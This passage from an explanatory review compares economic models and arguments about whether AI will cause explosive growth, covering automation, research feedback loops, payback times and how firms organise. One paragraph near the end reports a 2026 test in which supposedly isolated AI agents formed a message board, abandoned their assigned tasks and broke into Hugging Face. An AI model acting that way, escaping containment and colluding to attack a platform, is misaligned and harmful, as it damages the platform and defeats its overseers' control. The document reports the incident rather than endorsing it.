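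Jones and Tonetti test this on official statistics for American private business from 1950 to 2023, along with agriculture and four industries: computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. The statistics cover output, capital, labour and incomes but don't show which tasks machines took over. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, firms automate the tasks on which they spend more labour than usual. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people and hard for machines.

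To estimate when tasks were automated, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead of hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, which they had considered. They asked it to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over nearly 2% of the remaining human tasks each year.

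Jones and Tonetti fairly call this step "heroic." In their printed instructions for the car industry, they ask ChatGPT to consider how many farms have automated the task, apparently by mistake.

With these inputs they split TFP growth into two parts:

growth of TFP = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

1.2% ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

The baseline includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity. The machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people do. On these figures, nearly all productivity growth since 1950 has come from machines that improve faster than the people they replaced.

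They then consider what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, with machines improving at the same rate as before but never taking over another task. TFP growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been 87% lower than it actually was. The cost disease would have taken full effect, and capital's share of income would have dropped to almost nothing, compared with 42% in reality. The losses in other sectors are smaller, ranging from 20% of TFP growth in computers to 57% in motor vehicles, though outside agriculture the sector calculations don't stop automation until 1987.

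The 87% estimate can survive a fairly large error in σ, but not a large error in ChatGPT's dating of automation. The loss is still 57% with σ at 0.1, and it is 134% with σ at 0.5, which would mean that productivity had fallen since 1950. But if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated minimum for machines' lead drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the loss. The idea that growth came from automating new tasks is plausible without ChatGPT's dating, but the 87% estimate is not.

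### A slow future and a fast one

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti let research benefit from automation too. The economy spends part of its output on research, new ideas improve the machines, and the machines take over more tasks, including research. They run this model at two speeds. In both, people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection.

In the slow run, machines keep the 3.6-point lead they have had since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast run, machines throughout the economy improve as they have in the computer industry, where their lead was 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite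 income, so that date is best treated as the point where the model stops being valid.

Both runs start in 2020, and the fast one starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the American economy's usual rate. Its dates therefore apply only if the break with the past happened six years ago. If machines everywhere began today to improve the way computers do, the same path would reach its explosion in the mid-2060s.

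The forecasts have changed between versions. The May row below uses figures from Jones's slides for a talk on 1 May. In the slides, he calls the fast run "Moore's Law Everywhere," after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip.

| Date in 2026 | σ | Slow run: extra income per person in 2060 | Fast run: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 19% | No fast run |
| March | 0.3 | 13% | 9.6% |
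| May | 0.2 | 15% | 13% |

The slow run gives much the same answer for the next few decades in every version, but its long-run results differ far more. In Jones and Tonetti's January version, growth eventually exploded even if people always kept a small, shrinking share of the work. With the March inputs, the feedback from machines to ideas is just too weak for that, and growth instead rises slowly towards 19% a year over a century or more, so it doesn't stay slow forever in either version.

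Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can ever do the last few percent of tasks. Their examples of work that people may do for decades yet are running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. In the slow run, whether machines can ever do these tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years. In the fast run, whether growth explodes around 2060 or falls back towards the 0.5% rate at which people improve depends on it. The question therefore matters mainly to those who already expect the fast run.

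Even the fast run is slow by technologists' standards. In the May figures, growth is 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, so Moll and Ho would win their bet against 15% growth by the end of 2033.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes and expect a mixture of them. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. *Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, presents the delay as good news because it may give people time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI. The delay was then 75 years, but the fast run, added the following month, cuts it to about 40.

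### Coey's critique

Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind. Writing on 11 March, he criticised the January version, which had no fast run. He says there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts.

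One of his objections is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines in the same proportion at every task, while real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Jones can hardly dispute that incentive, since he says himself that weak links earn high returns. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) offer theoretical support in *Data-Driven Automation*, which models automation that depends on data. When tasks are complements in their model, investment leans towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

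Jones and Tonetti can answer that this incentive is old. Fixing the weak links of 1950 also earned high returns, so inventors worked on them, and the historical growth rate of about 2% a year already includes that effort. The objection would change the forecast much only if AI made research better at removing bottlenecks than it used to be. AI may well do that, but the incentive alone doesn't establish that it will.

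Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input beside capital and labour. Investment could increase their number quickly, which would get around the slow improvement of human workers. But Jones and Tonetti already allow for new ways of doing a task, such as tilling with an ox and later with a GPS-guided tractor, and they show that adding one is equivalent to making machines or people more productive at that task. Digital workers count as machines here because firms can buy more of them. Making them a separate input adds nothing unless they also improve faster, or at more tasks, than earlier machines did. Coey may be right that they will, but adding the input to the model doesn't show this.

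Coey's objection to parameters fitted to the past is stronger. Jones and Tonetti base their figures for how research turns into ideas on earlier experience, but AI may change that relationship by helping scientists find and combine existing work or choose better experiments. The January version tested a small change of this kind, a one-time 25% rise in research productivity, which left output 22% above trend after twenty years, compared with 4% without it. Such a large response to a modest change suggests that the slow forecast is sensitive to the assumption Coey questions. The fast run, which appeared eighteen days after his post, goes further, but its speed is based on the computer industry's past rather than on any measurement of AI.

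Coey points out that people and AI often work on a task together, whereas in the model each task is done by either a person or a machine. Jones and Tonetti can respond by splitting the work into smaller tasks, so that the machine reads the scan and the doctor talks to the patient. But if AI also makes the doctor better at talking to the patient, then the model's assumption that people improve by 0.5% a year is too low. Jones and Tonetti have no data to support that figure, and it determines the rate to which growth eventually falls in the runs where people always keep some tasks.

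The model also does not treat AI that improves AI separately, because it groups ideas about AI with all other ideas. Jones and Tonetti have not answered this objection. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their work with a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Coey offers no model or growth forecast, and he admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

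### Robots by 2030

After hearing Jones speak, the blogger Bayesian Investor replied in July 2026 with a forecast of at least 30% growth by 2040. The blogger accepts the model's structure but argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, and by then to do whichever of Jones and Tonetti's hard tasks growth depends on. The blogger thinks putting this date into their model should produce roughly the forecast growth.

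The point about σ is only partly right. If machines did every task, slow human improvement would no longer limit output. But the blog predicts other weak links after 2030, such as the supply of energy. The formula applies to shortages of electricity as well as nurses, and a low σ makes either shortage reduce output more. Growth of 30% would require the energy supply to expand very fast, or the economy to find ways to use much less energy.

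The blog also correctly objects that the data stop too early, in 2017 for four of the industries and in 2023 for private business as a whole. Hardly any of the data come from the period when AI could do a broad range of office work, so they can't show whether the pace of automation has changed.

But the evidence for robots by 2030 is thin. The blog relies on the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests, claims that the pattern extends to physical work, and cites two papers on robot dexterity. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. Driverless cars finished a desert race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later they have yet to replace most drivers. Driving is a single physical task with enormous investment behind it, while a robot that can rewire an old house and then look after a patient has to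 master many tasks.

By ChatGPT's count, people still did about 19% of the tasks in American private business in 2023. If machines keep taking over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, people will still do more than 16% of all tasks in 2030. Bayesian Investor's forecast implies that hardly any of the tasks needed for growth will still require people by then. Repeating the count in 2030 would take little effort, and even a rough count should show which prediction was closer.

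## The case for explosive growth once machines can replace labour

In Jones and Tonetti's model, people limit growth because they keep doing some essential tasks and improve at them slowly. Forecasters who expect explosive growth mostly accept this, but they think machines will take over those tasks too, leaving the economy with no input that improves slowly.

If enough firms order more lorries, factories will build more. But a firm that wants more workers mostly has to hire them away from other firms, because the size of the workforce depends on how many children people had decades ago. Labour is also the largest input. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu puts its share at 65 to 70% of world output.

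Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is one of the main advocates of this argument. If AI could do everything a worker does, an economy could manufacture workers, as it does lorries. Those workers would produce more output, and part of it would pay for more workers. AI would not have to be cleverer than people for this to work. Besiroglu says a machine that duplicated humans would have the same effect.

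He also has a stake in the outcome, because he now runs Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. In its launch statement, quoted in thezvi's *You Better Mechanize*, the company describes the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year as its potential market. Its investors include Sholto Douglas and Dwarkesh Patel.

### How fast a machine worker pays for itself

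If machines can replace workers, the pace of growth depends on how long a machine takes to earn back its cost. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, Besiroglu illustrated this at a Stanford seminar in October 2025 with a data-centre processor that costs about $50,000. It does roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. With software as efficient as the brain, it could produce as much as a human worker and pay for itself within a year. The owner could then buy a second processor, and the two could pay for two more the year after.

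A simple formula covers other cases:

growth of machine workforce = share of earnings reinvested ÷ payback time in years − share scrapped each year

| Payback time | All earnings reinvested, nothing scrapped | Half reinvested, a fifth scrapped each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 200% a year | 80% a year |
| 1 year | 100% | 30% |
| 2 years | 50% | 5% |
| 5 years | 20% | −10% |
| 10 years | 10% | −15% |

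The machine workforce would start as a small part of the economy, so GDP would grow more slowly than this at first. Its growth would catch up as machines came to do most of the work. But the right-hand column shows that growth drops from 30% to 5% if the processor takes two years to pay for itself instead of one.

The payback time is very uncertain. In an interview with Patel, Besiroglu gave the example of a $30,000 processor that earns $50,000 to $100,000 a year and so pays for itself in four to seven months. He rounded this up to a doubling time of about a year. Including the cost of electricity and buildings would lengthen the payback time, but the efficiency of the software matters more. If software needs ten times as many calculations as the brain to do a person's job, replacing one worker takes $500,000 of processors instead of $50,000, and the payback time becomes ten years. Besiroglu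 admits that nobody really knows how much computing an adequate substitute for a worker would need.

The example also assumes that a machine worker keeps earning a human wage as millions more join it. For that to happen, the economy has to build offices, laboratories and factories for them to work in. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, include this extra capital in a standard growth model and leave out all technical progress. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

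cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. At an investment rate of 20%, which is normal for Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. Their own estimate of the cost, again based on the brain, is also $15,000, so the condition only just holds.

The same formula gives growth rates for dearer workers, before subtracting wear and obsolescence.

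| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if the economy invests 20% | Investment needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% of output |
| $30,000 | 19% | 32% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 46% |
| $100,000 | 8% | 75% |

With the $50,000 processor from the Stanford seminar, the economy grows 13% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but is less than half the rate Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that AI workers could cost around $100,000 a year and still produce explosive growth if society invested enough. If $100,000 were instead the purchase price of an AI worker, explosive growth would require investing three quarters of everything the economy produces.

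The model assumes that depreciation is far below 30% a year, which overstates growth, because a processor that lasts five years loses about 20% of its value annually. It also holds the price of computing constant, which understates growth if that price keeps falling. If it fell by 22% a year, the rate Aghion and Bunel used, a $50,000 machine worker would cost $15,000 after five years. The calculation is therefore decent evidence for double-digit growth after full automation, but weaker evidence for 30% growth.

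### When research speeds itself up

Machine workers could also do research, which gives the argument a second loop. Growth economists describe research with an equation for the production of ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it like this:

yearly improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research effort. The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ at 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

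growth of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With human researchers, A keeps growing at a steady rate only if R grows fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently AI software runs. Doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β).

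If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If the difference is 0.2 and the first doubling takes one year, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take just under eight years in total. If λ is smaller than β by the same amount, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the eleventh takes four years and growth slows toward zero. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant.

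The ratio λ/β is the number of times technology doubles when total research effort doubles, so the research loop explodes on its own only if the ratio exceeds 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy. If AI research worked like research in general, automating it would not be enough to cause explosive growth.

The investment loop can make up the difference. Suppose that doubling all machines and AI workers multiplies output by 2^b, with technology held fixed. Doubling research effort as well multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β). Output then more than doubles if

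λ/β + b > 1

If copying every factory and office doubles output, b is 1. With λ/β at 0.32, doubling everything then multiplies output by about 2.5, which is enough for more than another doubling. The condition fails if b falls below 0.68, which could happen if land, energy or minerals were hard to expand. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of the literature that automating all production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research might not.

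People who expect explosive growth disagree about whether software will improve itself before it transforms the economy. Many AI researchers expect that it will. Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that they doubt it, because research needs experiments run on computers as well as ideas. They think chips, data and the wider economy have to grow along with the software.

Estimates for software are higher than 0.32, and close enough to 1 to leave the question open. Besiroglu and his colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteers log every proposed improvement and test it in games against the existing version. They measured research effort by the number of tests and progress by the computing saved. Doubling the effort produced slightly less than twice the progress, so if Stockfish were improving itself, its progress would gradually slow.

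Tadepalli objects to treating research effort as a single quantity, because the standard equation then implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead measures capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, separately from efficiency, how much work it does with a given amount of computing. An explosion needs both, because research must wait for people to do any tasks that AI can't, however efficient the AI is, and AI that is capable but inefficient only spreads the same computers over more tasks.

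A sustained explosion requires returns to research above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. AI progress explodes in 49% of the simulations. That share rises to 85% in the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and falls to zero in the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of those gains differ about tenfold, so the 49% mostly reflects poor measurement. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is the bottleneck that worries Erdil and Besiroglu.

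Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the usual equation's assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a billion. Some work has to happen in sequence, so λ probably falls as the number of AI researchers grows. The article still predicts a technological explosion, but at a later date.

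Besides improving software, companies can get more AI research by designing better chips and building more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, chip design 65% and chip production 80%. These odds are judgments, and acceleration through chips would probably be slower because factories take years to build.

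### From automated tasks to economic growth

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model automation and research together and show that growth can be either steady or explosive. Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, gives a simple numerical version in Clancy and Besiroglu's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. In his example, researchers must complete every task on a long list to invent enough for 2% growth. Each year, every task takes 1% more hours because ideas get harder to find, but machines also take over 1% of the tasks, which frees people to work on the rest. The two effects cancel out, so growth stays at 2% even though automation never stops.

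If machines took over half of the tasks at once, each remaining task would get twice as many people, and progress would double for a while. But faster progress also means that ideas become harder to find sooner. In this example, growth eventually settles at about twice the rate at which machines take over the remaining tasks. Growth of 2% a year therefore requires machines to take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and growth of 20% requires about 10%. The other route to such fast growth is to automate every task, so that the number of people no longer limits research.

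Korinek and Suh assume that machines will take this second route. They rank tasks by how much computing each needs, and assume AI can do every task below a limit that rises exponentially. As Cunningham summarises it, their 18% growth comes from a scenario in which the limit passes the hardest human task within twenty years. In a faster scenario this takes five years, and output doubles every four years. In their business-as-usual scenario there is no hardest task, so people never run out of work that machines can't do.

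Wages fall by about 85% in the twenty-year scenario. As long as machines can do only some tasks, workers are scarce and share in the growth. Once machines can do everything, an employer will pay a person no more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. Everyone still has a job in the model, because wages fall until employers are willing to hire everyone. Besiroglu also expects low wages in the long run, though he thinks people who own shares or property could become much richer.

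In GATE, the Epoch AI model behind the 30% forecast, better algorithms and investment in chips increase the effective computing available for AI. More computing automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to make people as well off as possible over their lifetimes. With the default settings, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035.

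Much of this result depends on the planner. In the model, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, more than a fifth of world output. Actual investors spent far less because they didn't know whether AI would pay off and could not have built the factories in time. A forecast that starts with such a large investment is likely to be too early even if the rest of the model is right. Erdil doesn't adopt the 30% as his own forecast, partly because he has doubts about the model itself. Matthew Barnett, one of his co-authors, goes further in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. He is unsure whether growth would pass 30% even if AI matched people at everything and ran cheaply.

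*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several kinds of research. Progress in one can make another more productive, as when software research helps chip research, and extra output funds more of both. Diminishing returns might prevent explosive growth in each field alone, but strong enough links between the fields can produce it in all of them together. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years, though this result again marks only the point where the model stops applying.

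The 5% makes this result surprising, because it suggests that AI could transform the economy long before robots can do most physical work. But the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so the six years don't include the time needed to automate it.

### Technical trends and the forecasts built on them

Technologists mostly argue from trends in AI itself. The most prominent is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes successfully in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Tadepalli reported in October 2026 that the horizon had been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, it would grow from one working day to one working year in roughly three to five years. The tests mainly cover software and research, so the trend is better evidence about the research loop than about nursing or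 construction.

The computing used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months for a decade. In the *Asterisk* debate, Besiroglu put the total increase at 100 million times, but doubling at that rate for ten years gives an increase of only about a million times. He also estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality fell by about 60% a year, so a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $10,000 ten years later. From such trends he concluded that computing will go from being enough to automate 20% of tasks to being enough for 90% within a few decades at most.

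AI is also doing more of the work of building AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it, and predicts that AI will automate most AI research within a few years.

The leaders of AI companies go from such trends to growth forecasts in a sentence or two. Amodei forecasts growth of 10 to 15% a year, which is about what Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives for a $50,000 AI worker, although he does not derive it that way. OODA Loop quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that the coming decade "could see" growth of 30% and beyond, a forecast that is almost impossible to prove wrong because of the word "could". Douglas, whose advice Elon Musk endorsed, doesn't say how many doublings to expect.

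Amodei has been more precise about research. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successor autonomously, a passage that Lockwood quotes. If AI has not done this by January 2028, when that period ends, it would be evidence against his timing for the research loop, but not evidence that the loop can't happen.

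### Evidence on the research loop

Some of the companies that use automated research most report that AI has sped up their internal research, according to Tadepalli. But each company publishes different statistics, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the automation of AI research. Companies that sell AI also have good reason to report a speed-up.

The pace of AI progress alone can't settle the matter. Even if progress is steady, AI may be contributing to it, because progress might have slowed without AI's help if ideas are getting harder to find. Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes measuring the share of research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. We can roughly estimate the share from the fact that AI writes most of the code, but we can infer very little from it about productivity or bottlenecks.

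### Clancy's objections to Besiroglu

Clancy and Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks, which let them set aside most of their doubts about the technology. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu thought this had a 65% chance of happening if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and he put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century at 80%. Multiplying the two gives 52%, which matches the "about even" odds in his review with Erdil. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20%, with most of that probability on rates near the bottom of the explosive range.

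Clancy's main argument is that past automation did not speed up growth, and he sees no reason why automating thinking should be different. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. Firms could keep adding machines, and the workers moved to other jobs, yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. As wages rose, inventors also had more reason to automate the work people still did, but this did not raise growth either.

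Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required expensive changes around them. An AI that can do whatever a person does could take over many jobs at once without such changes. Engineers also had to invent each earlier machine, whereas companies can improve AI partly by buying more computing. This is a good answer only if AI can step into a worker's job without the firm having to reorganise around it, which most of today's AI cannot do.

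He also argued that growth could explode even if people kept a quarter of all tasks. Machines would produce far more in the other three quarters, and the people they replaced would help with what was left. Output could then rise by a factor of ten or a hundred. The weak-link formula can check this. If machines do their tasks in unlimited quantities and every displaced worker is equally good at the remaining ones, output rises by at most

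(share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1−σ))

With a quarter of tasks left, that is about seven times at σ = 0.3, the value in the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. It is 16 times at σ = 0.5 and about 100 times at σ = 0.7. Besiroglu's range therefore requires tasks to be easier to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti think.

The speed of automation matters just as much. A sevenfold rise adds about 22% a year over ten years, but only 7% over thirty. A hundredfold rise over thirty years adds about 17%. If automation takes several decades and people keep a quarter of the tasks, growth would be explosive only at the top of Besiroglu's range. Clancy and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth needs either much faster automation or automation of nearly all tasks.

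Clancy thinks "a billion little bottlenecks" will prevent both. Robotics may prove difficult, and some jobs leave no data for AI to learn from. Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress before anyone knows whether a treatment works. People may want human teachers, performers and judges. Doctors, plumbers and many others need licences, and new drugs need approval. Some work cancels itself out, as when rival advertisers or political parties all get better AI and none gains an advantage over the others.

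Besiroglu answered some of these objections. He said companies could launch a hundred rocket designs at the same time instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. This works for rockets, but a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, however many patients take part. On raw materials, he asked for evidence that the economy needs a given resource, that nothing can replace it and that its supply could not grow tenfold. This is a fair request, and Clancy did not name a material that meets all three conditions.

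Regulation is the objection Erdil and Besiroglu take most seriously. Countries have held back nuclear power and human cloning, which shows that they can forgo a technology. Besiroglu expects AI to be harder to stop because it would be worth much more and training gets cheaper every year. In the later interview with Patel, Erdil said it would be reasonable to put the chance that global regulation prevents explosive growth at 10 to 20%.

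Besiroglu also suggested that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to shape the rules. Clancy pointed out that this assumes the conclusion, because AI would give its owners that much power only if it had already overcome the obstacles and made them very rich.

Clancy expects different bottlenecks to hold back different industries, and does not claim that any one would be decisive. He expects the products of industries without bottlenecks to become so cheap that those industries hardly count in GDP. Besiroglu and Erdil object that economists rarely put numbers on these bottlenecks. They want to know which tasks will resist automation, how much of the economy those tasks make up and how badly they would limit the rest. The objection was fair in 2023, but Jones and Tonetti have since supplied such numbers. Growth in their fast simulation gets close to Besiroglu's 20% only if machines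 everywhere improve as quickly as computers.

By the end of the debate, Besiroglu had widened his estimate to between 25 and 75%. Clancy still doubted that economic models were very informative about conditions so far from any they had been tested on. He proposed that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled, which would take 55 years at 2% growth or six years at 20%.

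## The case for fast technology and slow adoption

Some economists share most of technologists' expectations for AI itself but still think economic growth will stay in single digits. In their September 2026 essay, Moll and Imas call themselves "extremely bullish on AI". They write that the predicted explosion in capabilities is already happening, and link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline.

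That is high by economists' standards. It adds 2 to 3 percentage points to normal growth, about thirty to forty times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07. After fifteen years at that rate, the economy would be 1.8 to 2.1 times as large as today, compared with 1.35 times at 2% growth.

Moll and Imas recommend first guessing how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Even doubling people's wealth in that time would take growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth is unlikely to jump to a new rate overnight. If it started at 2% and rose by the same amount every year, it would have to reach about 7.5% in the fifteenth year for the economy to double. The exercise helps guard against careless talk of 30% growth, but it can't show that a tenfold gain is impossible, because people's sense of what is plausible comes from a lifetime of 2% growth.

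Moll bet $40,000 of his own money against MacAskill's side, according to the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). He would still win the bet if growth reached 12% in 2032, even though that would make the essay look badly wrong.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that economic theory allows explosive growth. They derive it themselves by using innocuous-looking parameter values in an extended version of the Solow model, the standard textbook account of saving and investment. They object that such models rely on five assumptions, which they say must all hold.

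One assumption behind forecasts of rapid economic growth is that automation is fast and covers the whole economy. Suppose AI transforms a fifth of the economy while the rest keeps growing at 2% a year. For total growth to reach 10%, the transformed fifth would have to grow by 42% a year.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* replies that in its GATE model, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though growth above 30% requires automating 50 to 70%. But by the weak-link formula, automating 30% of tasks can raise output by at most 66% if σ is 0.3, or about 100% if σ is 0.5. At 20% growth, the economy would reach that limit in three or four years. It could keep growing that fast only if automation kept spreading quickly, which Moll and Imas doubt.

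People would also have to keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce. As those things get cheaper, spending may shift to work that is too messy to automate, to scarce physical inputs, or to "relational goods", which are services that buyers want a person to provide. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that people who object on the basis of a preference for humans may not be taking seriously AI that can flexibly replace human workers. This is a good answer for messy jobs but a poor one for relational goods, because even a much better machine would not be the human teacher that a parent wants.

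With σ = 0.3, the weak-link formula implies that automation could in principle raise output by 10% a year for fifteen years, or a little over fourfold, only if people keep no more than 37% of tasks. The formula overstates possible growth because it assumes that machine output is unlimited and that workers can switch to any job. Even so, teaching, care and live performance alone probably make up too small a share of tasks to rule out 10% growth by 2041. The case against such growth depends more on how long automation takes.

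Moll and Imas's next condition is that somebody buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes an older argument by the writer Martin Ford that an economy built on mass markets must decline under full automation, because workers and customers are the same people. Ford's conclusion is too strong, because money that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of machines, who can spend it or build more machines. Demand falls if they do neither. Governments can respond by giving people money, but a long slump would delay the heavy investment that explosive growth needs.

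They also list the absence of AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy economic value. This seems the least important of the five for growth over a decade. An attack that stopped a fifth of the economy for a month would reduce that year's output by about 1.7%. Only a series of such attacks would turn 15% growth into 5%, unless fear of them made firms reluctant to use AI at all.

The last condition is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. Double-digit growth probably doesn't require this. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives 13% growth if AI workers cost $50,000 each, even with no technical progress.

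A list of conditions that must all hold can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five independent conditions with a 60% chance each would all hold only 8% of the time. But these conditions are not independent, because an AI that could do any office job would speed up automation, take on messier work and help with research all at once.

### Why copies of a worker don't make a firm

Moll and Imas say that AI is different from adding a million new workers to the economy. Even a million people would produce little until somebody organised them into firms. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) build a theory around that problem. All three work at Google DeepMind, which Legg co-founded.

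In their model, people and machines differ in three ways. Skilled people are scarce, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing. People have different strengths, while copies of one AI have the same strengths and weaknesses. And the limits on how many people can work together may eventually not apply to AI.

The paper uses a small economy of coders and writers as an example. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, so a low score in either pulls it down. A coder or writer working alone gets only 1.8, but a firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each skill and gets 5. An AI that scores 3 at both skills would outscore any of these people tested alone, but a firm made up of its copies would get only 3, less than the human firm's 5.

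Output per worker also depends on the firm's size. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members spend more time in meetings and lose information each time they hand work over. The paper represents people's ability to work together with a coordination score, c. In the example, the size that gives the highest output per worker is

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

| Average coordination score | Best number of workers |
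|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Improving the AI's task skills makes every copy more productive but doesn't change the best size for an AI firm. Firms get larger as the AI gets better at coordination, slowly at first and then very quickly. Once coordination exceeds 1, each copy becomes more productive as the firm grows, so a single giant firm takes over any market big enough for it. Firms with human workers can survive in small markets.

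Jobs can disappear gradually or suddenly in this model. In one run, the AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.4 while its coordination stays the same, and a firm that employs both people and AI gradually lets its specialists go. In another, the AI's coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85, when AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones and specialist employment drops to zero.

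Imas and colleagues think this can explain why rapid gains in capability have changed the economy so little. Today's AI is good at individual tasks but still poor at coordination. They cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87% of tasks because of misunderstandings, lost context and faulty checking. They also cite OpenAI's Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

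Some of the paper's evidence could support the opposite conclusion. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity test set up a message board, and 700 of them broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The paper treats this as a failure of coordination because the agents shared false beliefs and abandoned their assigned tasks. But getting 700 agents to join one attack also takes a lot of coordination.

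The paper repeatedly describes its scenarios as outcomes of a model, not forecasts. The numbers in its example are illustrative, and it calls the example's formula "a little 'ad hoc'". Nobody has measured where current AI stands on the coordination scale, and the model doesn't specify when changes would happen. It offers a reason why adoption might be slow now, but doesn't show that adoption will stay slow. If firms change at thresholds, several years of small effects could precede a very large one.

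### Institutions that set the pace

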